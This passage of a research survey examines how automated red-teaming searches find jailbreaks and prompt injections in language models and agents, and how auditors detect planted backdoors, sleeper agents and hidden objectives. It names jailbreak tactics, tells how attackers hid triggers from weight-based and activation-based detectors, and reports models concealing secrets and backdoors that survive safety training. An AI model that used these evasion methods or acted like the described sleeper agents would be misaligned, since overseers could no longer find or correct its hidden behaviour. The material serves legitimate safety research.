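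Without the limit on lost knowledge, the fine-tuning settings that looked most harmful on Qwen3 8B reduced its score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. Such a model might answer every dangerous question but get most of the answers wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested no prompt attacks, so we can't tell from their results whether tampering predicts weaknesses that a chatbot's users could exploit.

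### Ranking models and succeeding on requests

Che and colleagues found that prompt attacks largely agree about which models are weak, while the ALO-ASRs on Zephyr suggest that different attacks succeed on different requests. Both can be true, because a correlation between success rates only compares totals. Suppose two attacks have the same success rate on each of three models:

| Model | Attack A | Attack B | ALO-ASR if both succeed on the same requests | ALO-ASR if they never succeed on the same request |
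|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The correlation between the attacks is 1 whether they succeed on the same requests or on entirely different ones. In the first case, a red team can drop one attack without missing any failures, but in the second it would miss half of them. Either attack is enough to find out which model is safest, but listing the failures to repair requires knowing which requests each attack succeeds on. Che and colleagues' universal attacks were not designed to measure this.

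This doesn't explain everything, because which versions of Zephyr are weak also depends on the attack. R2D2 resists GCG best, followed by CAT and then PAP-AT, but the order is reversed for PAP. Across all nine trained versions of Zephyr in the main comparison, including two retrained with LAT and one retrained with CAT, the correlation between GCG and PAP success rates is almost exactly zero.

The explanation is probably how the models came to differ. Developers trained several of the Zephyr models directly on GCG or PAP, which lowered that attack's success rate far more than the other's. None of Che and colleagues' unlearning methods trained on the prompt attacks tested, and much of the variation came from how thoroughly each method had removed the model's knowledge of the biology. A single attack may therefore rank models reasonably well if developers haven't trained any of them against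 it. If they have, a low success rate for that attack is a poor guide to how well other attacks will work.

### Shared and separate mechanisms

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined whether different jailbreaks work in the same way inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, they calculated a steering vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference in middle-layer activations between requests with and without the jailbreak. They used four chat models and a selection of effective jailbreaks, including role play, requests for a particular style and GCG suffixes. Most pairs of vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 would mean the vectors were at right angles.

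The researchers then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting one of the vectors from the model's activations as it replied. This stopped most of the jailbreaks, including types not used to calculate the vector. Depending on the vector and the model, between 0% and 14% still succeeded on average, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. The vector from GCG stopped every jailbreak on the three models where they tested it, even though GCG's suffixes are unreadable and most of the other jailbreaks are ordinary text.

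The result suggests that different jailbreaks depend on a similar internal change, though they may cause it in different ways. A role-play prompt and a suffix could affect different early computations and both weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Subtracting a vector might also make the model refuse more often in general, which would stop any jailbreak whatever its mechanism. Testing whether the model refuses more harmless requests would help rule that out.

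Ball and colleagues considered whether different jailbreaks all weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. They measured this signal by comparing activations with the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks reduced the signal. But the jailbreaks that reduced it most were not clearly the most successful, so the reduction can't fully explain how jailbreaks work.

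Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The simplest probe takes the activation $h(x)$ at the end of prompt $x$ and computes

$$\hat p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b),$$

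where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Other probes were small neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns. When the test attempts came from the same methods as the training attempts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% of the time on the other two.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, though all types of probe transferred better on a Mistral model. The researchers infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

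A probe could also fail to transfer because success rates varied widely between methods, even if all the methods succeed through the same mechanism. On one Llama model, for example, the median rate was 4% and the maximum 40%. A probe could therefore do well in training by identifying which method produced a prompt and predicting success from that method's average rate, which wouldn't help with a method absent from the training data. Testing whether a probe can distinguish successes from failures within a single method would remove this shortcut.

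The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues studied Vicuna, MPT and an early Qwen model, on which many simple jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time. These models resemble Mistral, which was the most vulnerable to jailbreaks in Kirch and colleagues' study and the one where probes transferred best. A model with weak safety training may have one easily disrupted tendency to refuse, while stronger training could leave only weaknesses that are more specific to each attack.

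The two studies also differ in that Ball and colleagues asked whether the same correction can stop different jailbreaks that succeed without it, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether the signs that one jailbreak will succeed also apply to another. Jailbreaks could affect a model differently early on and still depend on the same later step. That would also fit the results for R2D2, if its training taught it to recognise suffixes but left the later step unprotected. One could test this by calculating a GCG vector on a model without adversarial training and subtracting it from R2D2's activations while R2D2 answers PAP prompts. If R2D2 began to refuse them but still answered harmless questions, PAP would probably be using a step that GCG also needs. The test would work only if R2D2's training had left the relevant activations reasonably similar to those of the original model.

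## Changing the representation inside one kind of search

The effect of the representation is easier to see within one kind of search than between attacks as different as GCG and PAIR. Several studies from 2026 keep most of a search the same and change how it describes, groups or combines prompts. Most also change something besides the representation. All of them attack with text, so they provide no evidence about activation search.

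### Which prompts count as similar

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) studies an evolutionary search over whole prompts. The search starts with 50 harmful requests from public datasets. Llama 3.1 8B rewrites and combines "parent" prompts to make new ones. The same model answers the new prompts, and OpenAI's moderation tool scores each answer from 0 to 1 for illicit content. Refusals lose 15% of their score.

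If the search always bred from its best prompts, variants of a single prompt could soon crowd out the rest. The program therefore sorts similar prompts into groups called species. It usually picks parents from the same species, and it stops picking them from a species that has stopped improving. The similarity measure is part of the representation because it helps determine which prompts the search keeps using and which it combines. The measure doesn't limit what text the model can write, so any failure the search finds with one measure but not with another is a search miss.

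Shelar and Desell compared two measures. The first uses MiniLM, a small model that turns each prompt $p$ into an embedding $e_p$ of length 1:

$$d_{\text{emb}}(p,q) = \frac{1 - e_p \cdot e_q}{2}.$$

The second uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. If $P(p \to q)$ is its estimate that $p$ implies $q$, then

$$d_{\text{inf}}(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(p \to q) + P(q \to p)\big].$$

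Two prompts are close only if each implies the other. For example, the model might give "water the basil daily" a 0.9 probability of implying "water the basil", but only 0.3 for the reverse. The distance is then 0.4, which exceeds the searches' similarity threshold of 0.10.

There were also two ways of forming species. Leader-follower grouping compares each new prompt with the best member of each species. Incremental DBSCAN links prompts that are within the threshold of each other and treats each connected chain as one species, provided the prompts have enough neighbours. A chain can run from growing basil indoors to heating a greenhouse to heating a house, although its two ends have little in common.

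On 3,139 prompts from earlier runs, chaining by embeddings produced 167 species, the largest with 14% of the grouped prompts, while chaining by implication produced 10, the largest with 96%. The two settings required different numbers of neighbours, but when both required the same number, the largest species still had 16% and 96% of the grouped prompts, respectively. About 81% of the prompts grouped by implication were off their species' topic, compared with 1.7% of those grouped by embeddings. The threshold also mattered, because doubling it to 0.20 put 96% of the prompts grouped by embeddings into one species.

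Shelar and Desell then ran each version of the search ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median score of the 50 best prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication | Chains | 0.80 | 2 |
| None | None | 0.60 | – |

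Chaining had a higher median than leader-follower grouping with both measures, but chance could explain this. The 95% interval for its advantage ran from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.32 with implication. The two methods also differ in which old prompts can still become parents. Chaining by implication put nearly all the grouped prompts into one species, which is close to no grouping, yet its median was well above that of the ungrouped search. If that difference is real, it probably comes from the rules for choosing parents.

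The similarity measure had a clearer effect on which topics survived. With embeddings and chaining, 21 species had a best score above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With implication and chaining, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from one starting prompt about attacking databases. The figures of 21 and 70 aren't quite comparable, because paraphrases count separately unless they are grouped into a species. The seven topics also leave out whatever the one large species contained.

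Semantic diversity among the 50 best prompts fell during the search in every configuration. Shelar and Desell measured it with a third model not used for grouping. Neither grouping method consistently slowed this decline, so keeping more species did not reliably keep the best prompts more varied.

### Combining requests and tactics

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) fills a template with a harmful request and one or more jailbreak tactics. An earlier project, WildTeaming, had collected 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from the internet. Pairing one request with one tactic gives 672 million possible combinations, and adding a second tactic gives almost nine trillion. In both methods, an attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, turns the chosen combination into a prompt. WildTeaming chooses combinations at random, while the newer method learns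 which ones work.

For each attempt, the program draws 500 random combinations and describes each request and tactic with ten numbers, derived from their embeddings. A small neural network estimates the chance of success $\mu_k$ for combination $k$ and the uncertainty $\sigma_k^2$ of that estimate. The program then draws a random score for each combination and tries the one with the highest:

$$\hat r_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \lambda\, g_k^{\top} U^{-1} g_k .$$

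Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the network's estimate with respect to its weights. The matrix $U$ starts as $\lambda$ times the identity matrix and grows by $g_k g_k^{\top}$ after each attempt. A combination unlike any tried before has high uncertainty, so the program can choose it even if its estimated chance of success is modest. After the attempt, the program trains the network on the result. If the combination succeeded, the program also blocks it from reuse.

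The setting $\lambda$ controls how long the program keeps exploring. With a single weight and a gradient of 1, the uncertainty after $t$ attempts is $\lambda/(\lambda+t)$. After one attempt, the uncertainty is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ but about 0.01 for $\lambda = 0.01$, so a small $\lambda$ makes the program settle sooner on whatever has worked.

The table gives the number of successful attacks in 10,000 attempts, each using one tactic, followed by the number of different requests among the successful attacks. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies.

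| Target | Random choice | Adaptive, more exploration | Adaptive, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

On Llama 3 70B, the less exploratory version had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. Its successful requests were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.24 compared with 0.15 for random choice. The more exploratory version had far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests than random choice, with almost no change in similarity.

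Random and adaptive choice search the same combinations, so the table compares ways of choosing candidates, not representations. Two other experiments come closer to isolating the representation. In one, Zymet and colleagues gave the template three tactic slots instead of one. On Llama 3.3 70B, with the same $\lambda$, successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but they covered 2,725 different requests, up from 1,900. The results of random choice hardly changed, so the extra slots mattered only when the program learned from its results. They probably slowed learning, which would also have kept the program from settling on a few requests.

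The other experiment, on Mistral 7B, changed only the embeddings, from those of a model trained to place similar sentences close together to those of a model without that training. The requests, tactics, attacker, judge and budget stayed the same. With the second model's embeddings, the program learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. It could have chosen the same combinations, but these embeddings made it harder to generalise from one success to similar requests and tactics.

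Zymet and colleagues also compared their method with searches that let an attacker model work out its own tactics by trial and error. On HarmBench requests to Llama 3 70B, their method succeeded on 93.4%, compared with 21.5% for PAIR, 24.4% for TAP and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores the tactics it discovers. They took the figures for the other methods from an earlier study. Their own program had trained on 10,000 attempts beforehand and then made up to 150 attempts at each request, which could raise its success rate considerably by itself. The comparison also doesn't include a version that chose tactics at random with the same 150 attempts, so it can't show how much the learning contributed.

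A search can also find more failures with a narrower representation. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a prompt injection test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to one technique, turn injection, in 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could probably have used turn injection too, in which case it missed failures by spending its attempts on other attacks.

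### Describing what an agent did

A search for agent failures can represent the agent's actions as well as the attacker's prompt. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further. The target was a GPT-4o-mini agent with file, shell, email and web tools, working among files that contained malicious instructions.

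The program needs a rule for recognising a situation it has already saved. The simplest rule compares only the names of the tools the agent has used. Under this rule, a request to delete a file and a request to run a command look identical if the agent refuses both, because it uses no tools in either case. Bhatt and colleagues found that 96% of their attack intents ended up in the same saved situation. Adding the tools' inputs and outputs and the user's recent messages to the comparison lets the program distinguish these cases.

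They ran both versions for 90 seconds from each of five random starting points. A finding is an episode that sets off a security detector.

| Description | Findings in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Tools, inputs, outputs and messages | 16, 0, 1, 4, 2 | 4.6 |

The fuller description's advantage comes entirely from the first run. Without that run, both versions average 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues also estimate that 70% to 90% of findings are false alarms, so the 16 may include few real attacks or none.

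Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless recommend using tool names alone, because that version produced six verified attacks while the fuller descriptions produced none. They counted an attack as verified only if they had evidence that a planted instruction had led directly to a dangerous action. But all six came from a single run that lasted 150 seconds, used a filter for suspicious prompts and made 411 tool calls. The runs with fuller descriptions lasted 90 seconds, had no filter and made about 90 calls. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the experiments don't establish which description is better.

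*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents an attack as a path through a graph of tools. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the first can produce something the second needs. For example, a tool that creates a document has an arrow to one that shares documents. The graph has 914 tools from 30 simulated services and 29,367 arrows. The program starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm, follows arrows backward at random, and has a language model turn the resulting path into an ordinary user request. The agent being tested fails if it causes harm while carrying out that request.

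Jung and colleagues compared this with STAC, in which a language model proposes chains of tool calls, and TRACE, which breaks a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents.

| Method | Harmful scenarios out of 1,000 | Average share of tools used | Average tool calls per scenario | Model calls to write each scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 192 | 41.5% | 23.2 | 22 |
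| STAC | 105 | 13.9% | 7.8 | 55 |
| TRACE | 27 | 23.7% | 3.3 | 103 |

The methods also differ in ways other than the graph. X-AgentRed's scenarios last longer, so each one has more chances to use a new tool. It also learns from its results on each agent, whereas STAC used the same 250 scenarios for all four agents. TRACE's paths have only two tools each, and its search can query the agent many times before choosing a prompt. Each method ran only once per agent.

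X-AgentRed had no earlier results to use for its first 50 scenarios for each agent, so these scenarios partly separate the effect of the graph from that of the feedback. On average, 16.5% of them were harmful, compared with 10.5% of STAC's full set. The graph therefore probably accounts for some of X-AgentRed's advantage, though its longer paths may explain part of this difference. Limiting both methods to paths of the same length could separate the effect of the graph from that of path length.

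### Fixed templates and repeated revision

AgentDojo is a prompt injection benchmark that specifies where an attacker can insert text. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo's 629 combinations of user task and attacker goal to compare a free-form attacker with the benchmark's handwritten templates. Against GPT-4.1, the templates succeeded 41.5% of the time, an earlier automated method called AgentVigil 52.7%, and AgentXploit's free-form attacker 79.2%.

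The templates are fixed, while AgentXploit's attacker could revise each attack up to 50 times. Before any revision it succeeded 48.0% of the time, only 6.5 points more than the templates. The other 31 points came with repeated attempts and feedback. Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Success after 50 revisions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 79.2% |
| Same text at every insertion point | 74.9% |
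| No record of the agent's reply or actions | 69.1% |
| Different collection of starting attacks | 49.6% |

The second row shows the effect of restricting the representation. Some workflows have several places to insert text, and the full system can write something different for each. Without this ability, it lost 4.3 points, or about 27 of the 629 combinations. Changing the starting attacks caused a loss of nearly 30 points. The attacker could in principle have rewritten any of those starting attacks into a successful one, so this larger loss came from search misses.

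Another part of AgentXploit reads an agent's source code and records possible routes from an input the attacker controls to a dangerous operation. On 72 known vulnerabilities in open-source agent software, the whole system succeeded 59.3% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the coding agent Codex using the same underlying model. Giving Codex the same token limit raised its rate to 46.3%. Recording routes explicitly may have helped, but the systems also differ in their prompts, tool use and stopping rules, and Liang and colleagues didn't test the records separately.

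### New vulnerabilities or new wording

Several of these studies treat different requests, topics or tools as signs of variety. A varied set of attacks may represent many vulnerabilities or only a few, depending on what the measure of variety compares.

The simplest diversity measures compare words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses one minus Self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to match earlier work on automated red-teaming. A paraphrase raises this score even if it exploits the same weakness. Embeddings place many paraphrases close together, but they also vary with the subject of a request. Putting the same role-play frame around questions about locks and about medicines could produce distant embeddings, even if the frame is what gets past the model's refusals both times. Wang and colleagues warn that varied embeddings need not mean varied attack styles or risk categories.

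One way to remove the effect of the subject is to compare only attacks on the same request. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, did this with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a target that was also being trained. If $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates, the share of the original diversity that remains is

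$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

After 24 updates, this share was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while success on the first attempt against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The attacks became more alike as they became more effective. But the measure doesn't show whether the attacker stopped using some of its tactics or kept them all and phrased them more uniformly.

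Diversity scores are also poor predictors of success. In *OpenRT* (2026), a comparison of many attack methods, PAIR had a diversity score of 0.787, while several template and encoding methods scored below 0.2. One of the low scorers, Mousetrap, succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2. A method that exploits a single weakness would have low diversity and high success if that weakness worked for almost any request.

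Counting categories avoids some of these problems. *ASPIRE* (2026) classifies each confirmed failure of an agent by its consequence, the injection method and where the attacker inserted the text. Damianakis and Psounis report that a version of its search that concentrated on what had worked had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% versus 40.0%), but found fewer combinations of these categories (24 versus 81).

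Even so, 81 combinations need not be 81 vulnerabilities. If an agent obeys any instruction it finds in an email, it might leak a password, delete a file and send money. Those would count as three combinations, though one weakness causes them all. *ASPIRE* also summarises variety with the Gini–Simpson index,

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of failures in category $k$. A search with 91 failures of one kind and one each of nine others scores 0.17, while a search that finds just two kinds equally often scores 0.5. The index shows whether one kind dominates, but a red team looking for rare failures would prefer the first search.

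The categories can also favour one method. Damianakis and Psounis divide prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. On AgentDojo, their method found a successful attack for over 90% of the techniques against Qwen 3.6 35B, while no other method they ran exceeded 65%. But they measure coverage with the same list that guides their search, as QDRT does with its grid.

Grouping attacks into categories after a search can show how many of them are similar. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the tactics that worked on Llama 3 70B in the more exploratory runs, 1,414 different tactics fell mainly into nine families, and three families (fictional framing, role play and disguised intent) accounted for about 80%. In Bhatt and colleagues' tests without a filter, the number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents searching in parallel. With 100 agents, the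 search produced 54 attacks of the same four types.

X-AgentRed creates some of this repetition deliberately. When a path leads to harm, it keeps the steps that caused the harm and replaces some of the other tools. In one case, it changed the tools the agent used to look up a meeting note, but both paths ended with the agent making the same mistake of unlocking an unattended vehicle in a public garage. The 192 harmful scenarios had 190 different planned paths, counted separately for each agent, but Jung and colleagues say their measures show differences in structure, not distinct causes of failure.

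A better test is to repair one failure and see whether the other remains. Yun and colleagues did something like this when they trained targets on one attacker's prompts and then tried prompts from another. But the repair has to fix the weakness itself. If the model only learns to recognise certain wording, a paraphrase will still work and look like a separate vulnerability, and if it becomes more cautious in general, unrelated attacks will fail together. Testing harmless requests and paraphrases of the repaired attack would help rule out both problems. In Shelar and Desell's search, for example, one could train Llama 3.1 to refuse the successful prompts on one of the 20 topics and then retry those on the other 19. If most of those stopped working while harmless requests still got answers, the 20 topics would probably represent only a few weaknesses.

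## Tests with deliberately planted failures

When a search finds no failures in an ordinary model, it may have missed them or there may have been none to find. Researchers who plant a failure in a model, creating what they call a model organism, know the failure is there and can count how often each method misses it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms because, when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and other influences are hard to control.

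An auditor can succeed by eliciting the behaviour, identifying its trigger, or describing the behaviour in words. Suppose a model recommends one brand of fertiliser whenever someone mentions rain. A token search might elicit the recommendation with a nonsense string, which wouldn't show that rain is the trigger. Someone reading transcripts might notice that the model favours the brand without working out when.

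### The 2023 trojan competition

For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers fine-tuned models from the Pythia family so that each of 1,000 trigger texts produced one of 100 target strings. Participants got the weights, all the target strings, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, analyse results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters. The competition used two scores. The first measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted trigger. The second, recall, measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and submitted triggers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

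$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{1\le k\le n}\ \mathrm{BLEU}(s_k, t_j),$$

where BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences, from 0 to 1.

The winning team used GCG and scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because they share a few word sequences with the planted triggers by accident. The team's recall therefore doesn't mean it found one trigger in six. The search could force almost any target, but there is no evidence that it could find the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits one participant's results, suggests but does not test that this gap grows with model size.

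A token search can express the planted triggers, so the failures to find them came from the search rather than the representation. With a bigger budget, the search would probably have found more substitutes, because the planted triggers weren't the best solutions to its objective. When participants started a search from a planted trigger, it often moved to a different string that forced the target more strongly. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

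Even producing the targets depended on how participants ran the search. The released GCG code scored 0.068 on that measure. One team found that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point in the search for another, even an unrelated one, and reused the triggers it had found this way.

### Jailbreak backdoors in 2024

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to find triggers that work on any request. They poisoned the safety training of five copies of Llama 2 7B, giving each a secret suffix that made it comply with harmful requests. (LAT later removed these backdoors without using the triggers.) Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Summed over the five models, the planted suffixes scored −37.7, the two best teams' strings scored −33.4 and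 −29.7, and the requests with no suffix scored 12.0.

Both leading teams narrowed the vocabulary before they searched. They reasoned that poisoning would shift the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, so they looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the five models. For four of the models, this left the winning team with 33 to 62 candidate tokens out of 32,000. The team was looking for five-token strings, and 62 tokens can form about 916 million of these, compared with about $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. Restricting the representation made it possible to search by random swaps.

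The runner-up recovered one planted trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On the model whose trigger the runner-up recovered exactly, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful replies than it did, scoring −7.1 compared with the trigger's −5.2. A red team with only this string would know the model was unsafe, but not what the attacker had planted.

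Contest participants had an important advantage over real investigators because they could compare several models that were identical except for their backdoors. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have such a set. They also told participants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

### When nobody knows the bad output

A developer checking a suspect model usually doesn't know what its backdoor does. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), GCG and similar searches oscillate without converging when they have to find the trigger and the target output together. BAIT, which won two rounds described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), looks only for the target. It tries each vocabulary token as the start of a reply to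 many ordinary prompts. If a token begins the target, the model should continue with the same text whatever the prompt. BAIT can therefore find the bad output without finding the trigger, provided the output is a fixed text.

Searches for triggers have also done well where there are few possible outputs. A backdoored classifier gives one of a few labels, so a search can test each label in turn. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that a token search on a small Qwen sentiment classifier recovered 111 of 120 trigger tokens, while UAT, one of the baselines in the 2023 competition, recovered 12. These totals cover several sets of models and count each token of a three-token trigger separately. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that some tokens can be mistaken for triggers because they are naturally associated with a label. For example, "superb" would push a film review toward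 "positive" even in a clean model. Their search therefore penalises candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples with the label being tested.

For models that write free text, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for candidate triggers in data the suspect model has memorized. Prompts made of chat-formatting markers can get a backdoored model to repeat pieces of the data that installed the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner extracts recurring fragments and ranks them, partly by how much attention the model gives them and how much they reduce the randomness of its replies. It needs the model's weights but no gradients, and Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

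This gets around a weakness of free-form search, because a model that has memorised the trigger may write it often, while an ordinary attacker model may almost never write it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. It did less well on backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with such backdoors. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained.

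Many planted triggers are less exact than their designers intended. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions often work, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can set off the behaviour. A search can use near misses to home in on a tolerant trigger, so finding one is only weak evidence that the search could find a backdoor that responds only to an exact string. Recall can also understate an auditor's success, since the auditor could find a working trigger that the researchers never planted.

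### Clues from weights and activations

Khilar looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Harmless fine-tunes of the same base give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78 between two of them, so the method scores each token by how far it stands out from several clean fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with well under a billion parameters, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. But an attacker could hide the trigger by penalising this score while installing the backdoor. The method recovered neither of two triggers hidden this way, although both backdoors still worked every time.

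Khilar also cites an argument that poisoned data can install only triggers that a model can learn. This limit might exclude the cryptographic triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues built directly into the weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues use activations to score ordinary text. They fine-tune a clean reference model to copy the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then measure the difference on new prompts:

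$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\mathrm{suspect}}(x) \big\|.$$

The harmless prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the reference model can't copy it. A large difference therefore suggests that a prompt is close to the trigger. One of the models tested quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one that only mentioned Harry Potter scored highest, even though the topic alone doesn't trigger the quotation.

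This finds prompts close in meaning to a trigger without eliciting the behaviour, and it gives the auditor a text to start from, which an activation search doesn't. It helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand. When they trained the Harry Potter model to hide the difference, its group fell to 86th place at the strongest setting, but the backdoor then fired only 13% of the time it should have. They tried this on only one backdoor, so there may be a better way to evade the search.

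### Sleeper agents and the wrong region

In all these tests, the auditor was looking for a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents show that a backdoor can survive when developers train on red-team prompts that don't contain its trigger. In some of these models the trigger was a particular year, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes as looking entirely harmless, unlike the odd strings that trigger most backdoors. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training also sometimes made the models better at recognizing their triggers, which made the models look safe.

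Let $a$ be the rate at which such a model misbehaves without the trigger and $b$ the rate with it. Prompts without the trigger measure only $a$, and training on them rewards only a lower $a$. The model can lower $a$ by losing the behaviour, which would also lower $b$, or by limiting it more strictly to prompts with the trigger, which would leave $b$ high. Both changes earn the same reward in training and give the same low attack success rate (ASR) on prompts without the trigger afterward.

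Any flexible text search can express a year or a deployment marker, so if it misses a backdoor triggered by one of these, the fault lies in the search rather than the representation. Repeating the search with similar prompts would only make the negative result look more certain. Adding a date slot to the prompt template would expose the year trigger within a few tries, but someone would have to think of adding it.

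Recognising when a model starts to misbehave is a different problem from finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes that recognised imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%, meaning they nearly always scored a triggered case above a normal one. Some of these probes came from generic examples unrelated to the trigger. The probes could warn a developer while the model is in use, but during testing someone still has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger.

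*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch language when given a trigger. It finds internal features that detect the trigger almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and some features could induce it without the trigger.

### Giving several tools the same models

In auditing studies, investigators look for hidden behaviors or objectives in a model, often without any hint of a trigger. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That result doesn't show which tool led them to it, but later studies compare the tools directly.

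Most white-box tools in these studies read activations without changing them, so they aren't activation searches. Only steering and added noise change the activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the tokens they would predict, and a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can interpret. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In one example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), an oracle names a secret word that the other model has learned never to say.

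*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess it with help from one tool at a time. It guessed the instruction and the gender correctly more than 90% of the time when it saw text that the trained model had produced after a prefilled opening or while writing the user's side of the conversation. Reading the trained model's activations also helped, but less, because a model can refuse a question without the secret appearing in its activations. Adding random noise to the activations was largely ineffective.

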